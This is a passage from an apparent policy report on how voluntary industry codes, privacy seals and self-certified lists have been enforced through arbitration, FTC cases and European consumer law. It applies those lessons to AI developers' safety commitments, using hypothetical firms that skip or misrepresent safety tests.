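In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which contained several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The following month, global clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. No law required brands to sign, but those that did entered a contract with the unions.

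Under the contract, inspectors examined the factories that supplied the brands and set deadlines for repairs. Each brand had to make its suppliers meet the deadlines, and had to agree commercial terms with them that made the repairs affordable. If a union thought a brand was breaking these promises, it could complain to a committee of brand and union representatives. It could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, in which a panel of private judges makes an award that ordinary courts can enforce. The union had to prove only that the brand had not done what it agreed to do, whereas the FTC, in a deception case, would have to prove that the brand had misled shoppers about something they cared about.

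The unions brought two cases in 2016, each against a global fashion brand. According to *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered the cases, the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it had jurisdiction and that the claims could proceed. It also ordered that the brands' names be kept secret. The unions explained in IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* that the dispute was about whether the brands had enforced the repair deadlines and made the repairs affordable.

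Neither case reached a hearing on the merits. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before its scheduled hearing. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, plus $300,000 to the unions' fund for supply chain workers. IndustriALL called it one of the largest payments a brand had ever made to fix dangers in its supply chain. By July 2018, both brands had met their settlement terms, and the tribunal closed the cases.

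The tribunal therefore never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord. The money was modest for a multinational company, and the secrecy order prevented customers from taking their business elsewhere. Even so, the unions obtained money for repairs within about two years of filing the first case, whereas Responsible Care had gone more than a decade without expelling anyone.

The Accord worked partly because the unions were well placed to enforce it. They represented the people in danger, could check a factory's repairs against a written deadline, and had an international law firm acting for them. An AI safety contract would need a similar counterparty. An agreement solely among developers, such as those in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would leave enforcement to rivals, who might prefer to overlook one another's breaches. A government, an insurer or a large customer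 would be better. Pellam's promise to test every model before release is as definite as a promise to replace a fire door by June, but the counterparty would also need a contractual right to see the test records.

### The case for weak codes

Defenders of weak codes argue that strict ones put companies off. Walmart and Gap, for example, declined to sign the Accord and helped found a separate scheme. A weaker code can attract reluctant companies, which then learn from better ones and feel some pressure to keep up. Responsible Care held workshops on good practice and meetings where chief executives could see who was lagging. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, and Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop note that the electricity and paper industries had based programmes on it.

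There is some evidence that good practice spread. The American chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the years that King and Lenox studied, and they suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. But tighter regulation could also explain the fall. The accident results are better evidence for the defence, though they suggest that practices spread most easily when they also protect the company that adopts them. A weak AI code might therefore spread methods for protecting models from theft quite well, since a developer loses a valuable asset when a model is stolen. It would probably do less to spread tests like Pellam's, which mostly protect strangers.

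The evidence gives less support to the argument about reluctant companies. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law, which are the ones a weak code most needs to reform, were significantly less likely to follow through on the commitment.

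Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found something similar among certified companies in China, which chose how fully to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

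They also found that plants followed through less often on commitments made under an explicit threat of sanctions. So although continued inspection seems to make companies more likely to keep their promises, a regulator that threatens a company into making a promise may get little follow-through.

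## Privacy seals and self-certified lists (1997 to 2026)

In the 1990s, people shopping online could not tell what a website would do with their names, addresses and card numbers. American companies wanted to reassure them without new laws, so some paid an outside body for a privacy seal. From 2000, companies that wanted to receive personal data from Europe could also join a government list by declaring that they followed a set of privacy rules. The FTC can treat a false claim about a seal or a list as deception, and it has brought enough cases to show which false claims it tends to catch.

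### How TRUSTe awarded its seal

TRUSTe started in California in 1997 as a non-profit organisation and became the best-known issuer of privacy seals. Its founders included Esther Dyson, a technology investor, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015) against it, TRUSTe decided which websites qualified by comparing each one with its programme requirements, using scanning software, interviews, documents and manual tests.

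Websites had to display the seal on the page containing their privacy policy. Clicking on it took visitors to a page on TRUSTe's site that gave the holder's name, its seals and their validity date. An impostor who copied the image would not have such a page. TRUSTe also promised to recheck every holder once a year and could revoke the seal of any site that no longer met the requirements.

TRUSTe revoked its privacy seal only twice in its first ten years, according to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009). The paper also reported that users had sent TRUSTe 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and that TRUSTe had concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004, TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later sued Gratis for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users, which its privacy policy had promised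 not to do.

Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seals. TRUSTe collected a fee when it approved a site and nothing when it rejected one, so it lost income by being strict. Dyson later said that the organisation lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

### Edelman's test of the seal

Edelman suspected that the least trustworthy sites were the most eager to buy seals, the same adverse selection that King and Lenox had looked for in the chemical industry. To test this, he judged sites' trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in every web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

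He then matched these ratings with the seal issuers' membership lists for roughly half a million of the most popular sites among customers of a large American internet provider. He examined both TRUSTe and the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations.

| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
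| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out what a visitor should conclude from a seal. It should raise the visitor's confidence only if

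P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

where P(seal | trustworthy site) is the chance that a trustworthy site has the seal. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew that 97.5% of these sites were trustworthy should therefore have become slightly more suspicious on seeing the seal, and lowered the estimate to 94.6%.

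The gap persisted when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, because TRUSTe's customers might have run more complicated sites, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe's membership had also deteriorated. The share of sealed sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (These figures appear to cover all members, not just the popular sites, which is probably why the 2006 figure is below 5.4%.) Edelman had no ratings from earlier years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. He explained the decline by arguing that reputable founding members gave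 the seal a good name, and customers were slow to revise their opinion of it as worse sites joined.

The study doesn't show that those worse sites broke TRUSTe's rules. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for flooding people with email or bundling advertising software with downloads, and the rules for TRUSTe's website seal restricted neither. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of his findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to improve something first. Both could be right, because an entry check can improve every site that passes and still admit a group that is worse than average, if bad sites are more likely to apply.

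BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local bureau and examined them in more detail, so its better result suggests that stricter entry checks help. But the difference may be due to chance. The group included only three untrustworthy sites, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, and none of Edelman's regressions showed a statistically significant advantage. Strictness also limited the scheme's size. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

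### The FTC's cases against certifiers

ControlScan, an Atlanta company, sold privacy and security seals. In February 2010 the FTC accused it of awarding many of them after little or no checking. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) contrasts what four of the seals conveyed to visitors with what ControlScan had often done.

| Seal | What it conveyed to visitors | What ControlScan had often done |
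|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Personal information was safe with the site | Checked the company's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Registered Member | The site was working towards the card industry's security standards | Found a possible severe weakness, then never asked whether anyone was fixing it |
| Privacy Protected | ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy practices | Confirmed that the site had a privacy policy |
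| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy policy | Found that the site had no privacy policy |

Each seal also showed the current date, usually next to the word "verified". ControlScan updated the date every day, but it scanned some sites only weekly and never rechecked others.

ControlScan settled with a $750,000 judgment, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay, and the founder gave up $102,000. The court order (FTC, 2010) also gave ControlScan 30 days to notify every company that had received one of the seals since the start of 2007, and those companies had to take the seals down.

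The FTC announced its case against TRUSTe in November 2014. In its published requirements, TRUSTe told the public that it recertified seal holders every year. According to the FTC, it had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also required clients to describe it in their privacy policies as an independent non-profit. The FTC's second charge was that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it went on recertifying some clients that still used the old description.

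TRUSTe settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), TRUSTe may not misrepresent how or how often it checks companies, its corporate status, or who belongs to its programmes. For ten years it had to send the FTC sworn statements explaining how it assessed new and existing members of its programme for children's websites. The order lasts until at least March 2035.

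TRUSTe also paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The order described this as disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of wrongdoing. Disgorgement alone can never meet Becker's condition for deterrence, because a company that loses only its gains when caught still profits whenever it escapes detection.

These cases matter for AI because the FTC punished the certifier without proving that any certified website had mishandled data. If a reviewer advertised thorough examinations of AI developers but passed Pellam without asking for its test records, the FTC could pursue the reviewer for misdescribing its own work.

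The FTC has become more cautious about the theory behind its second charge, that TRUSTe gave others the means to deceive. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that in December 2025 the agency set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of giving users the means to generate false reviews. The change shouldn't protect a certifier that lies about its checks, because the charge about TRUSTe's missed reviews concerned the company's own statements.

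### How a company joined the transatlantic lists

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately, and the United States had no general privacy law. In 2000 the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce agreed on a compromise called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive European data if it promised to follow seven privacy principles, such as telling people how it used their data, keeping the data secure and providing a way to resolve disputes.

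The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016, and the court struck that down too in 2020. The current version, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

All three schemes rely on self-certification. A company declares to the Commerce Department that it follows the principles, says so in its public privacy policy, and appears on a public list. It must renew the declaration every year. Joining therefore creates a public promise that the FTC can enforce.

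World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* found no evidence that the Commerce Department had carried out any audit or significant review of Safe Harbor in its first decade. The department now examines each application. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), a company submits a draft privacy policy, which officials compare with the framework's requirements. They also confirm with the dispute-resolution body the company has named that it has registered there. The company may publish the policy only after these checks, and the department adds the company to the list once the policy is published. In the first year, more than 2,800 companies joined and the department rejected 33 applications.

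The department has also improved the list. Under Safe Harbor, former members sometimes disappeared from it. The current website shows when each company must renew, and separately lists companies that have left and why. Companies receive three reminders in the month before their certification expires. Under the *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*, companies that still claim to participate after the department has removed them risk action by the FTC.

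### Galexia's check of the Safe Harbor list

The first large count of false claims came from outside government. Galexia, an Australian consultancy, compared all 1,597 entries on the Safe Harbor list with the companies' websites. Its *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) found that only 1,109 entries belonged to current members. The rest included duplicates and entries for companies that no longer existed or had failed to renew.

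Only 348 Safe Harbor members, fewer than a third, met the most basic requirements. Many of the rest had no public privacy policy, or had one that did not mention Safe Harbor. Others did not name an independent body to hear customers' complaints. Another 209 companies had chosen a body that most customers could not afford. The American Arbitration Association, for example, charged a $950 administration fee plus at least $120 an hour, with a four-hour minimum, so a complaint would have cost at least $1,430.

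Galexia found 206 organisations claiming on their websites to be current members when they weren't. Trustmark issuers, including TRUSTe, had vouched for the membership of 36 of them. Twenty companies displayed a Commerce Department seal without complying with the scheme, and some had made their own with graphics software. Another 24 claimed that the department or the EU had certified them, although companies certified themselves. Galexia quotes one privacy policy that relied on a "Safe Harbor Act", which did not exist.

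Galexia needed only a web browser and patience to do this, though it tested compliance with just one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and dispute resolution. It could read a company's privacy policy, but could not see whether the company kept data secure or passed it to advertisers.

The number of false membership claims then grew. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told a committee of the European Parliament that Galexia had counted 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013, or about one in seven membership claims. The offenders included household names with hundreds of millions of customers. Connolly, who wrote the Galexia study, had given lists of them to the Commerce Department and the FTC, with little apparent effect.

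### Which false claims the FTC pursued

The British government has published the FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement*, which lists 65 of these cases from 2009 to 2022. Kelley Drye's *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website?* divides the 39 Safe Harbor cases into 36 about false claims of participation and three about breaches of the privacy principles. Sorting the 26 Privacy Shield cases the same way gives the following totals.

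| Period | Scheme | Membership claims | Performance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Safe Harbor | 7 | 3 (Google, Facebook, Myspace) |
| 2014–2015 | Safe Harbor | 29 | 0 |
| 2017–2022 | Privacy Shield | 23 | 3 (Flo Health, CafePress, Twitter) |
| Total | | 59 | 6 |

The division is not exact, because some membership cases, including EmpiriStat's, had a secondary charge about performance. Still, in about nine in ten cases the main charge concerned a claim that anyone could have checked against the list.

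Directors Desk, which sold online software to company boards, was one of the first companies to face an FTC case over a false claim of Safe Harbor membership. It had let its certification lapse but went on claiming to be current. In October 2009 the FTC announced settlements with Directors Desk and five other companies that had done the same. Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* points out that each could have avoided the case by renewing on time or editing its website. Hunton's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor-Related Enforcement Actions* (2009) reports that the penalty was a ban on misrepresenting membership of any privacy, security or other compliance programme.

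Connolly considered the Directors Desk case the low point in the oversight of Safe Harbor. The company had not told customers who would hear their complaints. It had chosen the American Arbitration Association, which by then charged $4,000 just to file a privacy complaint. This breached the principle on dispute resolution. The FTC had an easy case against Directors Desk over its membership, but took no action on its failure to follow this principle, even though outsiders could see it.

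The FTC became more active when Europeans complained. It brought 29 cases in the two years after Connolly's testimony. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* describes the first dozen, which involved companies ranging from internet providers to American football teams. Under Privacy Shield, the FTC settled with three companies in 2017, five in 2018 and 12 in 2019. WilmerHale's *FTC Steps Up Privacy Shield Enforcement Actions* (2019) linked the increase to the European Commission's calls for tougher enforcement. In 2019 the FTC also sent warning letters to 13 companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, more than three years after the court struck it down.

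By then the Commerce Department was looking for false claims itself. Fox Rothschild's *Enforcement Increasing Under EU-US Privacy Shield Framework* (2019) lists the department's methods, which included random web searches, a check of 100 randomly chosen organisations and a search for broken links to members' privacy policies. The FTC had about 100 referrals to investigate. It had also begun sending companies legal demands for information without waiting for a complaint, which could in principle expose false performance claims.

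Monitoring under the Data Privacy Framework was light at first. The European Commission reported that in the first year the Commerce Department relied mainly on web searches and checks of news and social media. The department detected no breaches of the principles and referred no companies to the FTC, but this is weak evidence of how the 2,800 companies were handling data, because a web search could hardly have revealed a breach. The department planned to automate its checks, but the European Data Protection Board, which represents Europe's privacy regulators, warned that automation could not replace individual investigations, as DataGuidance reported.

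Complaints from the public did not fill the gap, since people seldom know which company has misused their data. The Better Business Bureau's programme received 87 complaints from people in the EU that first year. Only two were eligible, and the programme closed both when the complainants stopped replying.

### The GoDaddy case

The FTC's case against GoDaddy, which hosts websites for other businesses, is an example of a performance case. GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security" and said that it complied with Privacy Shield, which required members to take reasonable and appropriate measures to protect personal information. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that GoDaddy had not taken such measures, and that this had led to several major breaches between 2019 and 2022, in which attackers gained access to customers' websites and data. Some visitors to those websites could have been redirected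 to malicious ones.

According to the FTC, GoDaddy had not used multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), monitored its systems for threats, or secured connections to its consumer data. None of these failures was visible on its website or on the Privacy Shield list. Investigators had to learn how the company's internal systems worked to establish them.

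The FTC made its order against GoDaddy final in May 2025 and did not fine the company. The order bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security or its compliance with any privacy or security programme, and requires it to set up a comprehensive security programme. GoDaddy must also hire an independent assessor to review that programme at the start and every two years afterwards (Hunton, *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices*).

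By the time the FTC acted, Privacy Shield had been invalid for more than four years. As of October 2024, the FTC had issued no decisions enforcing Privacy Shield's successor, although it was investigating several members. It appears to have issued none since, as of late 2026.

### Consent orders and the first offence

Most of these cases ended in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts restrictions without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC publishes the proposed order, takes comments for 30 days and then decides whether to make it final. A final order has the force of law, usually for 20 years. The maximum civil penalty for each violation was $16,000 when TRUSTe settled and had risen to $53,088 by 2025.

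Congress gave the FTC no general power to fine a company for a first offence of deceiving people. The FTC can seek penalties if a company breaks certain rules, such as those on children's data, or knowingly does something the FTC has already ruled deceptive in a case against someone else. But by law, consent orders do not count as such rulings, so the FTC could settle dozens of cases about false membership claims without gaining the power to fine the next company that made one.

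As a partial remedy, the FTC could once ask a federal court to make a company hand over its gains, as it did with ControlScan. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the FTC had relied on did not allow this. Other routes to compensation remain, but they are slower and narrower.

An order can still be expensive to obey, because a security programme and regular outside assessments cost money. Some orders require more. According to MSSP Alert's *EU-US Privacy Shield Four FTC Settlements*, two companies that had left Privacy Shield had to keep protecting the data they had received under it, or return or delete it. These obligations are probably enough for a company that had merely forgotten to update its website.

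An order that threatens future fines can change the behavior of a company that misuses personal data, because such misuse tends to be a continuing business. The order is much less likely to deter a company that can make a large gain from a single violation. A frontier developer that skips a safety test to release a model a month early has made its gain before any order exists, and it may be willing to promise never to do so again.

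### Google, Facebook and the second offence

Defenders of the system can point to some of the FTC's largest privacy cases, which did involve promises of this kind. Google was a Safe Harbor member in 2010 when it launched Buzz, a social network that drew on people's Gmail contacts. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail users' information for a new purpose without giving them the notice and choice that Safe Harbor required. The FTC's 2011 case against Facebook included a charge that the company had falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor principles. Both companies accepted 20-year orders requiring outside assessments of their privacy programmes every two years.

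The orders led to large fines. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating its own order. Twitter, which had been under an order since 2011, paid $150 million in 2022 for targeting advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security. That case also included a charge that Twitter had misrepresented its compliance with Privacy Shield.

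The FTC can punish false performance claims by powerful companies, and a second offence can be costly enough to matter even to them. The lists' contribution is less clear. Connolly noted that the cases against Google, Facebook and Myspace dealt with Safe Harbor only briefly. All three had made other promises to their users, so the FTC could probably have brought much the same cases without the list.

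Monitoring of the list did not uncover the conduct either. Buzz users could see that the service had exposed their contacts, Facebook users noticed when information they had kept private became public, and GoDaddy had suffered breaches. Customers could see the effects of each failure and complain, or at least ask questions. A skipped biological-weapons test has no such visible effects unless someone misuses the model, so an investigation would probably have to start with an employee or an auditor.

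The orders at least let an outside assessor check the company, but the company chooses and pays the assessor. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which assessed Facebook's privacy programme under the company's first FTC order, reported in 2017 that Facebook's controls were working effectively. The report covered a period that included the months after Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC's 2019 settlement gave the agency power to approve or remove Facebook's assessor, and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers told it.

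## European law against false claims of code membership (2005 to 2026)

The FTC brought its Safe Harbor cases under a general ban on deception that does not mention codes or seals. European law is more specific. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member countries had to apply from December 2007, lists several false claims about codes and quality marks among the practices that are always illegal. A separate clause covers companies that sign a code and then break it, so different rules would apply to Larkfield, which never signed, and Pellam, which signed and skipped a test.

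### Practices that are always illegal

For most practices, a court has to consider the likely effect on the average consumer, whom the directive treats as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The 31 practices in Annex I of the 2005 text are exceptions. They are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that any customer cared. The first four entries ban a company from:

1. claiming to have signed a code of conduct when it has not;
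2. displaying a trustmark or quality mark without authorisation;
3. claiming that a public or other body has endorsed a code when it has not;
4. claiming that a public or private body has approved the company or its product when it has not, or advertising a real approval while breaking its terms.

If Larkfield falsely tells consumers that it has signed an AI safety code, a screenshot of the claim and the code's list of signatories are enough to prove the case. Larkfield could not defend itself by arguing that its customers had never heard of the code. The ban on false claims of approval would also apply to companies like the 24 that Galexia found claiming certification by the Commerce Department or the EU.

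The second half of the fourth entry can apply to some companies in Pellam's position. If an independent auditor approves Pellam on condition that it tests every model, and Pellam skips a test but keeps advertising the approval, the automatic ban applies even though this is a performance failure. American counterfeiting law, by contrast, would probably exempt Pellam as a licensee. The entry would not apply if Pellam had only signed a code, since signing doesn't normally involve anyone's approval.

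### Breaking a code after signing it

Article 6(2)(b) covers a company that breaks a code it has undertaken to follow. The breach counts as a misleading practice if:

- the commitment is firm, not aspirational, and someone could verify whether the company kept it;
- the company indicates in its marketing, or in some other commercial practice, that the code binds it;
- the breach, in context, is likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as buying the product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

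The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, that governs how the traders who accept it behave. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI probably qualifies. A frontier safety framework that one developer writes for itself might also qualify, because the directive allows a code's owner to be a single trader.

Pellam's promise to test every model for biological-weapons risk is firm, and its test records would show whether it kept the promise. Clauses under which a developer "may" consult experts or "may utilize" a procedure would fail the firmness condition, so a company can avoid this provision by using optional wording. A statement of commitment can still be misleading, though. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, challenged FIFA's advertising for the 2022 World Cup, including a statement that FIFA and the host country had "committed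 to" a fully climate-neutral tournament. The Berlin Regional Court found the advertising misleading, but the case concerned environmental claims and did not depend on a code.

The effect on consumers is harder to establish, because Pellam could again argue that its testing mostly protects strangers. But people who buy jeans do not personally benefit from decent factory conditions either, and the European Commission accepts that ethical claims help to sell jeans. According to its guidance, quoted in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Summons* (2026), such claims may decide a choice between two products of equal price and quality. The guidance requires only a likely effect on the average consumer's decision, so a claimant need not find a customer who changed their mind.

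The directive separately bans false information about product tests if the information is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The statement on Pellam's website about testing every model could break that rule even if no code existed. Article 6(2)(b) matters most when a company advertises its membership of a code without repeating what the code requires.

The directive does not cover communications made mainly for other purposes, such as annual reports for investors. Pellam might argue that it wrote its safety documents for governments and researchers. The argument would be weaker if the page where consumers subscribe linked to those documents.

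Under Article 12, courts and authorities must have the power to make a company produce evidence for its factual claims, and to treat the claims as inaccurate if it doesn't. This would help claimants, because a court could order Pellam to produce evidence of the test, which it never ran. But a consumer group would first need a reason to suspect that Pellam had skipped the test, and enough confidence in its suspicion to pay for a lawsuit.

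### Sales to businesses

A hospital that buys Pellam's billing software gets none of this protection, because the directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. Misleading advertising aimed at businesses comes under older rules, which the EU re-enacted in a separate directive in 2006. Those rules ban advertising that deceives business customers and is likely to affect their economic behaviour, but they don't list practices that are always illegal. Even Larkfield could therefore argue that its false claim had not affected the hospital's decision.

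Individual countries may protect business customers more strongly. Britain also has separate rules for consumers and business customers. CAP's *The DMCCA and the BPRs*, an appendix to the British advertising industry's code, reflects this distinction. Developers that sell the same model to companies and the public benefit less from it, because a false claim on a page that both groups read can still be challenged on behalf of consumers.

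### Lidl

In 2010 campaigners used unfair competition law to challenge Lidl, a German discount retailer. Lidl belonged to the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a group of retailers with a shared code on working conditions, and had advertised that it supported fair conditions and opposed labour rights violations in its supply chain. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and the Clean Clothes Campaign commissioned a study of textile factories in Bangladesh that supplied Lidl. *Fair Competition! Complaint Filed by Consumers in Germany* (Müller-Hoff and Saage-Maaß, 2010) argued that shoppers must be able to trust what a seller tells them about how its goods were made.

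The Hamburg consumer protection agency sued on 6 April. It alleged that workers worked excessive overtime without extra pay, suffered harassment and had their wages docked as punishment, in breach of the BSCI code and international labour standards. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lidl lawsuit (re working conditions in Bangladesh)*, Lidl agreed eight days later to withdraw the claims, and the parties filed the agreement with the court. Lidl could also no longer mention its BSCI membership in advertising.

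The campaigners won quickly because Lidl gave in, so no court decided whether breaking the code had misled anyone. The agreement also did not require Lidl to improve factory conditions. Lidl could comply by staying in the BSCI and not mentioning its membership. An AI developer could likewise delete a safety promise from its advertising, which would be cheaper than carrying out the promised tests.

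### Samsung

The French campaign against Samsung lasted nine years and failed over who had the right to bring the case. In February 2013, Sherpa, a legal campaign group, and two other organisations complained to a prosecutor that Samsung's public ethical commitments were misleading. They relied on a China Labor Watch report that alleged unpaid overtime and inadequate safety measures at Samsung's subcontractors in China. The prosecutor's inquiries included a hearing with Samsung France's legal director and research on Samsung's website. The prosecutor dismissed the complaint in December 2014, and Sherpa called the inquiry superficial because it had not properly examined the factories.

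Sherpa and another group took Samsung to court directly in 2015, but withdrew when new evidence emerged. Sherpa and ActionAid France filed a fresh complaint in January 2018, which a prosecutor closed within two months. They then took the case to an investigating judge, who charged Samsung's French subsidiary with misleading advertising in April 2019. Samsung denied the allegations, saying it respected labour standards throughout its supply chain.

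In April 2021 judges annulled the charge because the groups lacked the official approval needed to file a complaint about deceptive marketing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Samsung lawsuit (re misleading advertising & labour rights abuses)*. France's highest court rejected their appeal, and the groups had to pay part of Samsung's legal costs. Sherpa and ActionAid France complained in *Samsung case on deceptive commercial practices grounds* (2022) that the decision let multinational companies profit from ethical promises they did not keep.

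The 2005 directive allows this outcome. It requires countries to let people or organisations with a legitimate interest challenge unfair practices, but national law determines who they are. In Germany the plaintiff was a consumer agency with an undisputed right to sue. UFC-Que Choisir, a French consumer organisation that did have the necessary approval, filed its own complaint against Samsung in September 2020. The complaint was still open in March 2022, and no outcome appears to have been reported since. AI safety researchers with strong evidence against a developer might likewise have to persuade an approved consumer organisation to act.

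### Levi's

A newer Dutch case tests the same law against a company's own code. In April 2026 the Clean Clothes Campaign and four customers sued two European subsidiaries of Levi Strauss over claims such as "responsibly made". They allege that a Turkish factory unlawfully dismissed about 400 workers who had gone on strike, and that Levi's classed the events in writing as a "zero-tolerance violation" of its supplier code. They also say Levi's promised to leave the supplier if conditions did not improve, but stayed even though conditions had not improved.

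Levi's told Just Style, a clothing trade publication, that it had reduced its orders and was visiting the factory regularly to make sure managers followed a plan to correct the problems. It had removed many of the disputed statements in March 2026 after receiving a demand letter, according to *Levi's sued over misleading claims on labour conditions* (2026), a notice from SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that supports the lawsuit.

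Besides deletion, the claimants are asking for a correction at the top of the Levi's homepage for at least 120 days. The four customers also want Levi's to treat the dismissed workers as it publicly promised. If a court granted that last request, a company could no longer end the matter by taking down its promise. Dutch class actions normally include a three-month pause, so a judgment is unlikely before 2027.

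In all three cases, campaigners could use evidence from outside the company, because the people harmed knew what had happened to them. The Clean Clothes Campaign also had a written acknowledgement from Levi's. Campaigners against Pellam would probably have neither kind of evidence.

### Larger fines

The original directive left penalties to national governments, provided that they were "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A 2019 amendment, which countries had to apply from May 2022, limited that discretion in cases that authorities in several countries pursue together. The maximum fine in those cases must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million if its turnover is unknown. The amendment also gave consumers a right to remedies such as compensation.

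After leaving the EU, Britain replaced its version of the directive with its own law. The list of banned practices in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, Schedule 20* (2024) also begins with false claims to have signed a code. Breaking a code can still be a misleading action if the requirement leaves the company no discretion and compliance is verifiable. Under Britain's earlier regulations, from 2008, falsely claiming to have signed a code was a crime, but breaking one was the only kind of misleading action that was not a crime.

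Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. *We're Just Getting Started* (2026), a review of the new powers by the law firm Mayer Brown, warns that parent companies may be liable for their subsidiaries.

Suppose Pellam's turnover is $5 billion worldwide, including $1 billion from the EU countries pursuing it. Shipping a month early still gains it $20 million. A fine of 4% of its turnover in those countries would be $40 million, which would deter Pellam only if the chance of detection exceeded 50%. The British maximum would be $500 million, which would deter it if the chance exceeded 4%.

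Actual fines have been far below the maximum. The AA and BSM driving schools, which belong to the same group, added a compulsory £3 fee late in the booking process. The CMA fined the AA £4.2 million and ordered refunds of more than £760,000. If the refunds roughly match what the company gained, its total loss was about 6.5 times the gain. A penalty of that size would deter the company if the chance of being caught exceeded about 15%. The chance is probably that high for a hidden fee that every customer eventually sees at the checkout, but not for a skipped safety test.

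In its first year of direct consumer enforcement, the CMA opened investigations into 14 businesses and imposed £4.7 million in fines, according to its *Direct consumer enforcement one year on* (2026). Its decisions up to August 2026 concerned matters such as hidden fees and extra services that customers had not chosen, and none appears to have involved a false claim about a code. In July it opened an investigation into Microsoft over subscriptions to which the company had added its AI assistant, Copilot. The CMA's *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* (2026) describes the investigation, which concerns whether Microsoft told customers clearly about their options and the prices, not whether its AI is safe.

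For a case like Pellam's, the CMA's power to demand information may matter more than its power to impose large fines. The CMA sent 46 formal information notices in the first year. When Euro Car Parks repeatedly failed to answer one, the CMA fined the company £473,000, about three-quarters of the maximum fixed penalty, and the company appealed. A similar notice could require Pellam to hand over its test records, and the CMA could send one based on a tip-off too weak to support a lawsuit.

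### Sustainability labels

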